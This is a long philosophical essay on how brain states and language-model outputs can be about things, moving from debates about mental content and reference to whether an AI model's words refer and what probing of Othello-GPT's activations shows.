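In another case, a brain area that responds to faces also responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, philosophers less so. Favela and Machery suggest that the scientists' concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs, which can't be wrong.

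This gives some support to Bennett and Hacker's claim about the word, but less to their claim about the brain, because scientists could use a word loosely and still apply it to something it correctly describes. The description of the house example was also very brief. A single response to a house might be noise, and readers couldn't tell whether the person had judged that a face was there. P is part of a mistake only when Ben judges that Clara is Anna. A cautious scientist could therefore refuse to call the response to the house a misrepresentation without confusing representations with natural signs such as smoke.

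Richmond (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, objects that scientists use concepts for more than sorting things into kinds. Researchers model traffic as a fluid, but asking them whether traffic is a fluid would not reveal why the model is useful. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) similarly remarks that the lack of a definition has not held up research. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, the philosopher Rosa Cao is happy for neuroscientists to use the word "representation" in their own way, provided nobody pretends that this explains mental representation. The neuroscientist John Krakauer thinks the two uses are unrelated. He also thinks anyone who spends a week on a neurology ward will see that mental representations exist, because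 disease can selectively destroy people's capacity for them.

### A reader inside the brain

Rosenberg goes further than Bennett and Hacker and denies that anything has content. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), he starts with stop signs, which mean something only because drivers interpret them. If P is a physical thing like a sign, it seems to need an interpreter too:

1. A physical thing is about something only if something else interprets it.
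2. P is a physical thing.
3. Therefore, P is about Anna only if another part of Ben's brain interprets P as being about Anna.
4. That part can do so only if it has a state that is about both P and Anna.
5. That state is also physical, so it needs an interpreter in turn, and so on without end.
6. Ben's brain does not contain an endless series of interpreters.
7. Therefore, P is not about Anna.

Ryder's thermometer example leads to the same regress, but Ryder took it as a reason to think that some things have content without an interpreter, which means rejecting premise 1. The regress alone doesn't show which conclusion to draw, because that depends on whether a brain pattern needs a reader the way a road sign does.

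Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, uses a similar regress against a narrower idea, that nerve cells send messages in code. A code needs a reader who already knows what it stands for. Correlation isn't enough, because heart cells fire faster when someone runs, but few people would say they encode running speed. Brette still allows for representation, but proposes that it is a process with certain properties, not a set of inner messages that need a reader.

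Functional theories avoid the regress in much the same way. On Millikan's account, the frog's tongue shoots out when certain cells fire, and no part of the frog has to work out that the firing means food. The system uses the pattern without interpreting it, so it needs no second interpreter.

Rosenberg thinks such theories came close to explaining content but instead explain why there seems to be content when there isn't. He accepts Shea's theory as an account of what neuroscientists mean by "representation", but points out that Shea sets aside consciousness, justification, the giving of reasons and sentence-like structure, which are features of ordinary beliefs. This is fair, but a state might lack all of these features and still be wrong about something.

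Rosenberg also has a scientific argument, based on research into place cells and related cells:

1. The order and strength of firing in a rat's brain explain how it finds its way, without any mention of content.
2. Human brains acquire, store and use information about their surroundings as rats' brains do.
3. Therefore, the order and strength of firing also explain how people find their way, without any mention of content.
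4. If so, human brains contain no beliefs with content.

On the usual view, Ben's desire to meet Anna and his belief that she is at the station cause him to go there because their contents fit together. Rosenberg finds nothing in the rat's brain that works like this. He says researchers can use the neural firing alone to predict which path the rat will choose, without knowing anything about its past.

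Premise 4 is doubtful. A physicist could explain every movement of the atoms in a heart without mentioning pumping, and hearts would still pump blood. Besides, the explanation of the rat's behaviour does mention places, because researchers need to know where each cell fires to explain why the firing takes the rat to food and not into a wall. Rosenberg can call this connection mere information, meaning a change in probabilities. The disagreement is then about whether a rat that takes the wrong turning has got something wrong or has only failed to get fed, and more recordings of the same kind would not resolve it.

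Rosenberg regards the apparent content of thought as an illusion. He discusses an example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". They sound like nonsense until one learns that "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow", so that the sentence means that dogs followed by dogs follow dogs. Rosenberg thinks that learning this changes only the images that come to mind. This explanation seems incomplete, because people who picture different dogs, or none, can understand the sentence in the same way.

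### Stating that nothing has content

If nothing has content, then the sentence "Nothing has content" has none either. Many philosophers think that Rosenberg's view therefore refutes itself:

1. If "Nothing has content" is true, it has a truth condition, that is, a way things must be for it to be true.
2. Any sentence with a truth condition has content.
3. Therefore, if "Nothing has content" is true, something has content.
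4. Therefore, it is not true.

Rosenberg can't avoid the problem by limiting his claim to brains. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in 1990 that the best arguments against thoughts having content apply equally to sentences, and Rosenberg accepts this. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Veit (2022) also thinks we should take the denial of all content seriously, and contrasts it with the view of Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose denial that mental states have content leaves room for sentences to have it.

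A shorter version of the charge is that Rosenberg must believe there are no beliefs. This assumes that claiming something requires believing it, which he denies. Paul Churchland compared such objections to arguing that people who deny that a vital spirit exists must be dead, since only those with a vital spirit can speak.

Rosenberg answers the version about truth by saying that nobody has a satisfactory account of what truth is. On some theories, calling a sentence true only repeats it, so truth need not involve any relation between language and the world. He recognises that this reply creates a problem, because he also wants to say that neuroscience describes reality and that talk of beliefs does not. He therefore introduces the words "eurt" and "eslaf", which are "true" and "false" backwards, for whatever distinguishes theories that predict well from theories that don't. He leaves it to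 future research to discover what that is. His account of language relies on Brian Skyrms's models, in which signals spread among simple organisms because they help to coordinate behaviour, without any of the organisms thinking.

The charge weakens Rosenberg's case for thinking that we live in a world without content. He offers the place-cell findings as evidence, and they can support his thesis only if it makes some claim about brains. But the charge doesn't prove that anything has content. "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever someone says it aloud, yet a room can still be silent. Likewise, there could be a world without content, even though nobody in it could say so.

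His new wording doesn't help, because a theory predicts well only if what it predicts happens, and a prediction has to be about something. He could instead say that successful theories are noises and marks that help people to cope. But he would then need to explain why such noises and marks give anyone a reason to accept his conclusion. Until he does, the charge succeeds against his argument, though his conclusion could still be correct.

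### Being right and seeming right

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different problem for meaning without other people. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. Nobody else can tell when it does, and the diarist has only his impression that the sensation is the same as before. Whatever seems right to him will then be right, so Wittgenstein concluded that we can't talk about "right" here. He compared a similar attempt to check one's memory to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm that its reports were true.

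In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke developed this into a problem about all meaning. Suppose Ben has never added numbers as large as 57. He now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that Ben has always used "plus" to mean "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Ben's past answers fit both addition and quus.

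It doesn't help to point out that Ben is disposed to answer 125. He is also disposed to make slips, and these don't show that he means something else by "plus". The disjunction problem has the same structure, since Ben is disposed to respond to Clara as well as to Anna. We can extend Kripke's argument from words to thoughts as follows:

1. A state has content only if using it correctly is different from merely seeming to.
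2. No fact about a person considered in isolation makes this difference.
3. Other people can make the difference by accepting some of his responses and correcting others.
4. Therefore, a person has states with content only when we consider him as a member of a community.

Kripke said Wittgenstein's work had suggested the argument to him, but he did not endorse it. In 1984, Gordon Baker and Hacker rejected Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein and held that a person could follow a rule alone.

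Premise 2 leaves out functions. A male hoverfly turns in flight to intercept a passing female. Millikan argued in 1990 that evolution selected hoverflies for following a particular rule about how to turn, so a fly can break the rule even though no other fly corrects it.

Premise 3 also has a problem because communities can be wrong. If everyone in Ben's town mistook Clara for Anna, they would all accept "That's Anna" when Clara walked past, and all be mistaken. A mistake doesn't depend on other people correcting it, though their corrections are often good evidence of one.

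### Arthritis in the thigh

In a paper of 1979, Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same experiences, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His argument is:

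1. In the actual community, the man's belief is false, because nobody can have arthritis in the thigh.
2. In the imagined community, the belief that he expresses in the same words is true.
3. The ailment in his thigh is the same in both cases, so the beliefs must differ in content.
4. The man himself is the same in both cases, apart from his relations to the community.
5. Therefore, the content of his belief depends partly on his community.

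One objection is that the man's only mistake is about the word "arthritis". Burge can answer that the man was worried about his leg, not his vocabulary, and that he took the doctor to be correcting his opinion about a disease. This seems true of many people who use words they only partly understand. Someone could still argue that the man understands the word the same way in both communities, and that this understanding explains why he went to the doctor.

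Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that content sometimes depends partly on other people. It assumes that doctors already have thoughts about arthritis. It also concerns people who borrow words from others, whereas Ben could have recognised Anna without ever learning her name.

### Two observers and one object

Davidson gave other people a larger role. He thought that when a baby responds to a cat, nothing about the baby alone determines whether the response is about the cat or the image on the baby's retina. This is the distality problem. Suppose the baby's mother also sees the cat, and she and the baby notice each other's reactions. Their retinal images are separate, but the causal chains leading to their responses meet at the cat. Davidson called this triangulation, because surveyors locate an object by looking at it from two places.

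1. A creature's responses on their own do not determine which link in the causal chain they concern.
2. When two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other, the point where their causal chains meet determines it.
3. Nothing else determines it.
4. Therefore, a creature that has never interacted with another in this way has no thoughts about objects.

Davidson didn't think triangulation was enough for thought. Fish in a shoal react to one another and to a predator, but he denied that they have beliefs. He held that having beliefs requires the idea of being mistaken, and that only creatures with a language can have this idea.

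The causal chains don't meet at just one point. The lamp that lights the cat helps to cause both responses, and so does the person who let the cat in. A defender could choose the nearest shared cause, but that might be the surface of the cat's fur. Triangulation doesn't explain Ben's mistake either. If he and a friend both mistake Clara for Anna, their causal chains meet at Clara. Davidson could appeal to the earlier occasions when they learned who Anna was, but he would then need to separate learning from later use, which was already difficult for Dretske.

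Premise 3 is doubtful too, because one creature can bring two causal chains together. Ben can touch the cat as well as see it, and the chains through his hand and his eyes meet at the cat without anyone else's help.

### Predicting what Ben will do

For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behavior someone could reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, a method he calls the intentional stance. In a passage that Veit quotes, he says that there is nothing more to being a believer than being predictable in this way.

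Dennett's view allows for Ben's mistake and picks out the right object, because it considers everything Ben would do and not just one response. If we attribute to him the belief that he is looking at Anna, we can predict that he will wave, ask about her job and be embarrassed when Clara explains who she is. If he believed only that he was looking at Anna or Clara, he would have no reason to be embarrassed. A belief about his own retina would predict almost nothing. But the view gives content first to Ben, and P has content only if it functions as one of his beliefs or as part of one.

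The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Veit cites, noted that the method also applies to a mousetrap. We could say that the trap wants to kill a mouse, thinks one is within reach and thinks that snapping will kill it. Dennett accepts that no sharp line separates real beliefs from metaphorical ones, but he can reply that attributing beliefs to the trap adds nothing to a description of its spring, whereas nobody could predict Ben's embarrassment by studying his cells.

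This makes content seem to depend on the predictor's limits. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in Ben could predict what he does without mentioning his beliefs. Dennett replied that such a being would miss a real pattern, because Ben could greet Anna in countless physically different ways and the calculations would not reveal what those ways have in common. Veit, by contrast, concludes that a way of talking can be useful even if there is no content for it to describe.

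### Infants, octopuses and a castaway

Infants have people around them but no language. An octopus gets no care from its parents after hatching and lives mostly alone, returning to its den after hunting. A lifelong castaway, unlike Robinson Crusoe, has never belonged to a community. An example would be a girl who somehow survives alone on an island from birth and learns where turtles bury their eggs.

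| View | Infant | Octopus | Lifelong castaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and Hacker | Can see and want things, but has no symbols in its brain | The same | The same |
| Rosenberg | No content | No content | No content |
| Kripke's argument | Content only if we count it as one of us | Content only if we apply our standards to it | Content only if we apply our standards to her |
| Burge's argument | Doesn't apply until it borrows words | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
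| Davidson | No thoughts before language | No thoughts | No thoughts |
| Dennett | Beliefs, if attributing them helps to predict what it does | The same | The same |

One morning, the girl digs where she found eggs the day before, and there are none. She stops, digs a little deeper and then tries another part of the beach. We would naturally say that she thought there were eggs there and found out she was wrong, although nobody corrected her. Davidson would have to say that her surprise is only a reaction, like a fish's, because she lacks the concept of belief. We might suspect him of changing the subject. Veit reports Haugeland's similar complaint that theories based on social practices exclude animals and isolated human beings.

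Kripke anticipated part of this difficulty. He allowed that we can say Crusoe follows rules, provided we apply our own tests to him, and we could do the same for the girl. But suppose nobody ever hears of her island. If she was still wrong about the eggs, content doesn't depend on anyone applying tests to her. If she wasn't wrong, a passing sailor's opinion could have turned the same digging into a mistake, which is hard to believe.

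Infants raise a different problem, because they have to learn from the community. To learn the word adults use for a toy, a baby must be able to attend to the toy, and it may already look for the toy when it is hidden under a cloth. Davidson thought that thinking develops gradually, and that we have no good vocabulary for creatures partway there. He may well be right, but that makes it harder to insist that infants have no thoughts at all.

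### Who interprets the interpreters?

If P means Anna only because interpreters take it to, their own thoughts about P and Anna need content too. Veit quotes three premises from Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne that raise this problem for theories based on social practices. With a conclusion added, the argument is:

1. Taking part in social practices requires intelligence.
2. Intelligence requires aboutness.
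3. Aboutness requires content.
4. Therefore, social practices cannot be the original source of content.

Hutto and Satne themselves reject premise 3. They think simple creatures can be directed at things around them without representing those things truly or falsely, and content begins with social practices. This avoids the circle, but it implies that the girl on the island was not strictly wrong about the eggs.

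Dennett can answer that content doesn't require an actual interpreter. Ben's behaviour is predictable even if nobody predicts it, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. The same is true of the people who interpret Ben, so we don't need a first interpreter. This answer also works for the octopus and the castaway. But it means that content doesn't depend on interpreters in Dennett's view, since the pattern in Ben's behaviour would exist without them.

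Dennett's definition is still circular. To explain how someone could predict Ben's behaviour, we have to say that they attribute to him the belief that the woman is Anna, and that belief already has content. Solubility doesn't have this problem, because a chemist can describe dissolving without mentioning solubility. If Dennett could describe the pattern in Ben's behaviour without mentioning beliefs, that description would explain content, and no interpreter would be needed.

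Davidson accepted the circle. He held that we can describe how thought, language and the interpretation of other people depend on one another, but can't explain them in terms of anything simpler. This may satisfy someone who rejects Fodor's demand that aboutness "must really be something else", but anyone who accepts the demand will still want to know how thinkers could arise in a world that had none.

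## Do a language model's words refer?

Whether a thing's words mean anything is a separate question from whether its inner states do. In a biography of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the name "Peano" refers to him, but the book's words have only derived content, and it has no inner states that could be about him. An octopus has no words, but something in its brain may well be about its den.

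Both questions arise for a language model, an artificial neural network for predicting text, because it produces words and also has activations. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In pretraining, engineers adjust the network on a vast amount of text until it predicts the next token well. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT go through further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of different answers.

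A network that learns only from text may seem cut off from what the text is about. Someone who knew no Italian and had only an Italian dictionary would find each word defined by more Italian words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace this worry to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued similarly in 2020 that language models cannot learn meaning from text alone.

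### From Peano to the output

However, the text has a history. Peano's parents named him, and people who knew him used the name. Mathematicians wrote about his work, and later writers who had never met him mentioned him in textbooks and on web pages. Engineers trained a model on copies of those pages, and the model now produces the sentence "Peano published his axioms in 1889."

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that this history may be enough. In a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) quote in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they describe a model's inputs as "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They support this with the case of Luke, who has never heard of Peano until he reads an article consisting of one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete.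 Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false, but he says it about Peano. The argument is roughly:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only belief about Peano is false.
2. It does so because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.
3. A language model's "Peano" goes back to Peano through such people too.
4. Therefore, the model's "Peano" refers to Peano.

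The weak point is premise 2, because Luke may have something else that the model lacks. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history can explain its reference at all. To explain why a word refers to one thing and not another, we need a difference between the two. History distinguishes water from XYZ, an imaginary liquid that resembles it, because only water was present when people on Earth learned to use "water". But oxygen was present wherever water was, so history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag considers whether the rest of us defer to chemists, who might use the word only for pure H2O. But chemists use it more loosely, even at work. A chemist who wants warm water to heat a flask will accept ordinary water, though one studying isotopes may not.

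This is the qua problem again, and it affects human speakers as much as models. Whatever makes "water" refer to water did so before engineers collected any text. Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion requires only that a model can borrow a reference that people have already fixed. Ostertag replies that borrowing requires an intention to keep the reference, as Kripke held.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any intention needed to borrow a word's reference must be "pretty lightweight", since few speakers could describe it. It might only be an intention to belong to a community of speakers. They see no clear argument either way about whether models can have such an intention. Others argue that models can borrow reference without it. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns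 in its training text. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough, and points to children and to people who use a name involuntarily.

Koch's proposal is attractive because Kripke needed the intention mainly to distinguish continuing an old use from starting a new one. A model that produces "Peano" in sentences about axioms is clearly continuing the old use, whether or not it intends anything.

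### A name with two sources

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also try to explain reference without intentions. They think theories devised for human speakers may demand too much of machines. They borrow Evans's idea about "Madagascar" and propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Peano is presumably the dominant source of what the training text contains under his name, including the mistakes.

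The principle is harder to apply when the text mixes two people. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a model's training text contain the name "Anna Bell", which is the name of Ben's friend and also of a footballer:

| Passages containing "Anna Bell" | Dominant source | Whom an answer about Ben's friend seems to be about |
|---|---|---|
| 900 about the footballer, 100 about Ben's friend | The footballer | Ben's friend |
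| 500 about each | Neither | Ben's friend |
| All meant to be about Ben's friend, but 700 by reporters who had mistaken Clara for her | Clara | Ben's friend |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the name "Muhammad" to raise the problem. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the name, then when a model gives some other Muhammad his credit score, the name in its output refers to the boxer. If the name has no dominant source, it refers to nobody.

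Cappelen and Dever could sort the information by context before looking for its source. The 100 passages about Ben's friend mention her street and her job, while the other 900 mention goals, so each woman could be the dominant source of her own set. This would solve the problem when two people merely share a name, provided something in the model or the conversation determines which set is relevant. It would not help with the reporters, because all their passages belong to the set about Ben's friend. Clara caused most of what they wrote, but they meant Anna, and readers would say they had got her wrong. Evans's idea allows a name to change its reference in this way eventually, but surely not as soon as 501 passages are mistaken.

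The principle also leaves out anyone a user introduces. If a woman types that her neighbour Anna Bell has lost a cat, and the chatbot replies that it hopes Anna Bell finds it, the name seems to refer to the neighbour, who may not appear in the training text. Cappelen and Dever offer only a sufficient condition, so they could treat the conversation as another source. The reference would then depend on how the chatbot's use of the name continues earlier uses, and not simply on who is the causal source of most of the information.

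Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that most effects do not represent their causes, so even if Peano is the dominant cause of a vector inside the model, the vector need not be about him. That seems right, as the flowerpot case showed, but the objection concerns the model's inner states rather than its words. A photocopier can reproduce Peano's name even though no part of the machine represents him.

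### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's words mean nothing, however good their history:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

Their main support for premise 1 comes from ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. But most people would judge what she said to be false. So her intention fixes what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to understand it differently.

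Similar problems arise without ambiguous words. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses. If Malik is a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker with one set of conventions. If Sita says there is something in the boot, she might mean footwear or, in British English, part of a car.

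Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs nevertheless seem meaningful. A chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly may answer that a bat can. Readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and likely to be informative. They are treating the answer as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers find this way "ersatz", and say that people could also find it in Putnam's ant track.

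### Does every use need an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves allow that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, although the photocopier intended nothing. Carson had the necessary intentions, and the copier preserved her text. So premise 1 can require only that the right intentions appear somewhere in the words' history, not that the machine producing the words has them.

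Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with copying devices. On their view, a model copies individual tokens from human writing and arranges them in ways that depend on what people could understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose texts look just like ours but whose words have completely different meanings. Training on those texts would produce the same network and outputs. They conclude that the network responds to statistical patterns and not to whether anyone could understand the text.

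This may well be true, but a photocopier would also produce the same marks from the other community's books. Its copies would still mean what those books meant, so a process can preserve meaning without responding to it. The important difference is that a photocopier reproduces whole sentences that someone intended, while a model usually produces sentences that nobody has written before.

Suppose a box of magnetic words falls on the floor and three land in the order "Peano was tall". Nobody has said that Peano was tall, and in Grice's sense nobody meant anything by the sentence. But each magnet bears an English word, and it seems natural to say that the sentence means in English that Peano was tall. The ant's track is different because no history connects its marks with English. Someone who insists that the magnets have only ersatz meaning is probably using "literal meaning" for what a speaker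 says, and then premise 1 is much less surprising.

Ambiguous words remain a difficulty, because a sentence's history may include both meanings of "bat". In the answer about flying mammals, the rest of the conversation seems to settle which meaning applies. Sita's case shows that her intention can override the context, but context could still help when there is no such intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports a similar suggestion that intentions may help to determine reference when they are present but are not necessary for it. If a model produced "There is something in the boot" with no context at all, there might be no fact about which boot it meant. Some outputs would then be indeterminate, but it would not follow that all outputs are meaningless.

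New names raise a different problem. A chatbot might draw a castle out of typed characters and call one of its towers "Velm", a name no writer has ever used for it. If "Velm" refers to the tower, the causal chain from the training text can't explain why. Millière and Buckner report Lederman and Mahowald's answer that we may attribute intentions to a model if doing so best explains what it does. Pepp suggests a simpler capacity to have a particular thing in mind. Both answers appeal to more than copying, so an account that works for "Peano" may not work for "Velm". Perhaps "Velm" refers to nothing until a user adopts the name.

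### Could a model have the right intentions?

Premise 2 is harder to defend because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, not conscious plans. Sita has two concepts that she expresses with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. When she says "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept explains why she says it. She doesn't need to think about language or be able to describe what she is doing.

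They give several reasons to think that models lack even this. Software often splits text at points that have nothing to do with meaning. The letters "bat" get the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. The same type of network can process images or proteins, and nothing in its design marks its vectors as words. A language model's training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Finally, a model selects each token partly at random, and its answers to a repeated question may contradict one another, whereas Sita chooses between ways of expressing the same belief.

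The claim about vectors is true only of the first stage of processing. The network then changes each token's vector according to the tokens around it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which ends up with different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model can therefore distinguish the two uses of "bat" internally, but that doesn't show that either vector is about bats.

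The argument from training is also hasty. Engineers trained the network to predict tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that it does nothing else. Training might have produced states that help with prediction because they carry information about Peano or bats. A state can also limit the choice of words even if that choice is partly random. These replies show that premise 2 depends on what the activations represent, so nobody can settle it by describing how engineers build and train the network. They don't establish that models have implicit intentions.

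### Using an existing language

Grindrod does not rely on premise 2. He accepts that pretraining alone does not plausibly give a model states with the kind of content that thoughts have. A network trained on an artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably predict its next tokens just as well. But he thinks people have been wrong to apply theories of mental content, which explain how a thought can be about something. A language already has conventional meanings that a new user can draw on. Even if speakers' intentions created those conventions, it doesn't follow that everyone who uses them needs the same intentions each time.

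Grindrod develops the idea in two ways. One uses Evans's later account of naming practices, in which a community shares information connected with a name. Producers can meet the named person and add new information, while consumers rely on information that came from producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can all refer to him. Grindrod argues that models are only ever consumers. As evidence that they have stored the relevant information, he cites tests in which models identify "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a place and "NHS" as an organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS".

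This explains why a model can use "Peano" without any contact with Peano, and why models could not keep the practice going without people. But Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly so that a shared name would refer to the right person. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to settle whether a name refers to the footballer or to Ben's friend. He suggests that the later conversation might help determine the reference, but accepts that explaining words such as "that" will take much more work.

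His other approach uses Millikan's account of words, which doesn't require the speaker or hearer to be in any particular mental state each time a word is used. People keep using a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and this gives the word a function. Each new use is copied from earlier ones, and together they form a family. "Peano" keeps its function even when an utterance of it informs no one. Grindrod holds that a model's output belongs to the same family because the word's usefulness, which played no part in producing the ant's track, helps explain why the model reproduced the word.

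Grindrod excludes simple programs that choose each word by looking only at the one before it, because their analysis of past use is shallow. This exclusion seems doubtful. If such a program prints "York" after "New", it does so because people found "New York" a useful name for a city. That usefulness explains less of the program's behavior than of a large model's, but it still explains some of it. It may be better to accept that the program's words have meaning too, since this wouldn't imply that the program is sophisticated.

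### Five positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by asking whether a model has inferential or referential meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations among words, such as the one that lets us infer from "She bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. Referential meaning connects words with things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think models learn the inferential kind, and point out that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although there are no such machines. Holger Lyre is among those who think structures inside a model can also connect its words with things. In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that only chatbots could make this connection, because they learn from the people they talk to, but he has since changed his view.

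| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference through inner structure | Reference through a history of use | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meaning | No | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Relations among words only | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Inner models of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Lyre |
| Chains of communication | Yes | No | Yes | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
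| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only for chatbots | Butlin in 2021 |

Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that models have both kinds of meaning and get their reference from inner structure as well as history. History may best explain how proper names refer, and inner structure may explain how colour words do.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist view, which explains meaning by what goes on inside the language user. Søgaard reads them as allowing models only inferential meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even inferential meaning. An electrical switch can follow the same pattern as "and", giving an output only when both inputs are on, but it doesn't mean "and". They argue that "and" has its usual meaning only when it joins meaningful things. This is fair, but if the history of "Peano"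 and the other words gives a model's sentences their meaning, then "and" has something meaningful to join.

Søgaard objects that a history of use is too weak a requirement. A model that had failed in training and learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same connection with human writers as a successful one. He also imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one does so because it associates slamming with doors, and the other because it associates Benny with doors. Their histories don't explain why the first seems to understand English better.

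These are good objections to the claim that history gives a model understanding, but they barely weaken the claim that its words refer, since Luke refers to Peano despite understanding almost nothing about him. Søgaard uses "having semantics" to cover producing meaningful words, having meaningful inner states and understanding words, so some of the disagreement in the table may be only apparent. Bender and Koller could be right that a model understands nothing while Mandelkern and Linzen are also right that its "Peano" refers to Peano.

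The same distinction matters for Søgaard's objection to the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose engineers train a model further on conversations, but the model already does so well that none of its numbers change. The chatbot is then an exact copy of the original, and Søgaard finds it absurd that only one of them would have meaning. Identical things can differ in meaning because of their histories, as photographs of Judy and Trudy do. But both models learned "Peano" from the same pages, so they share the history that matters for the name. Conversations with users could give the inner states new functions, but they don't seem necessary for the words to refer.

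### From words to inner states

If a causal chain back to Peano is enough for a model's word "Peano" to refer to him, the word refers whether or not any of the model's activations are about him. A program that printed random sentences from his biography would also produce a name that referred to him. Using "Peano" to refer to him would then show that a model's words have derived content, but not that anything inside the model has content of its own.

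If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about intentions, meaningful words would show much more, because a model could produce them only if it had states that were about things. But we couldn't use the words as independent evidence of those states, because we would have to establish that the model had the right intentions before we could say its words meant anything. The octopus example shows that inner states could be about things even if the words were meaningless.

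The model's use of the name is better evidence. The model can answer new questions about Peano, rephrase its answers and usually distinguish him from Gödel. The history of the name is the same whether the answers are right or wrong, so it cannot explain why so many of them are right. Something in the network must help to explain this, either a state that is about Peano or one that only reflects how people write about him.

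## What the inner states of artificial networks represent

Researchers can inspect an artificial network far more thoroughly than a neuroscientist can inspect Ben's brain. They can record every activation, repeat an input as often as they like, and change one number while leaving the rest alone. These data rule out some answers about what a pattern in a language model means, but the question is still hard to answer. This suggests that a lack of data isn't the only obstacle to knowing what P means.

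### Reading, changing and inserting activations

One method uses a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some property from a network's activations alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a well-known early example. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The lists did not describe the board or the rules, yet the model tended to produce legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

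This is good evidence that the activations carry natural information about the board, but not that Othello-GPT uses the information. A written list of the moves also carries complete information about the board, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from it. If the activations only preserved such a list, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the position itself. Or the activations might include a record of the board that plays no part in choosing the next move. Millière and Buckner call this kind of decoding merely correlational.

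Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal record of the board. They altered the activations that their probes had relied on, as if a square had changed colour, while keeping the list of moves the same. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. This happened even for positions that no legal game could reach. Altering a record that the model did not use would not have had this effect. However, one later study found that Othello-GPT also relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb, and another found that models which do well on the usual tests differ in how coherent their inner models are.

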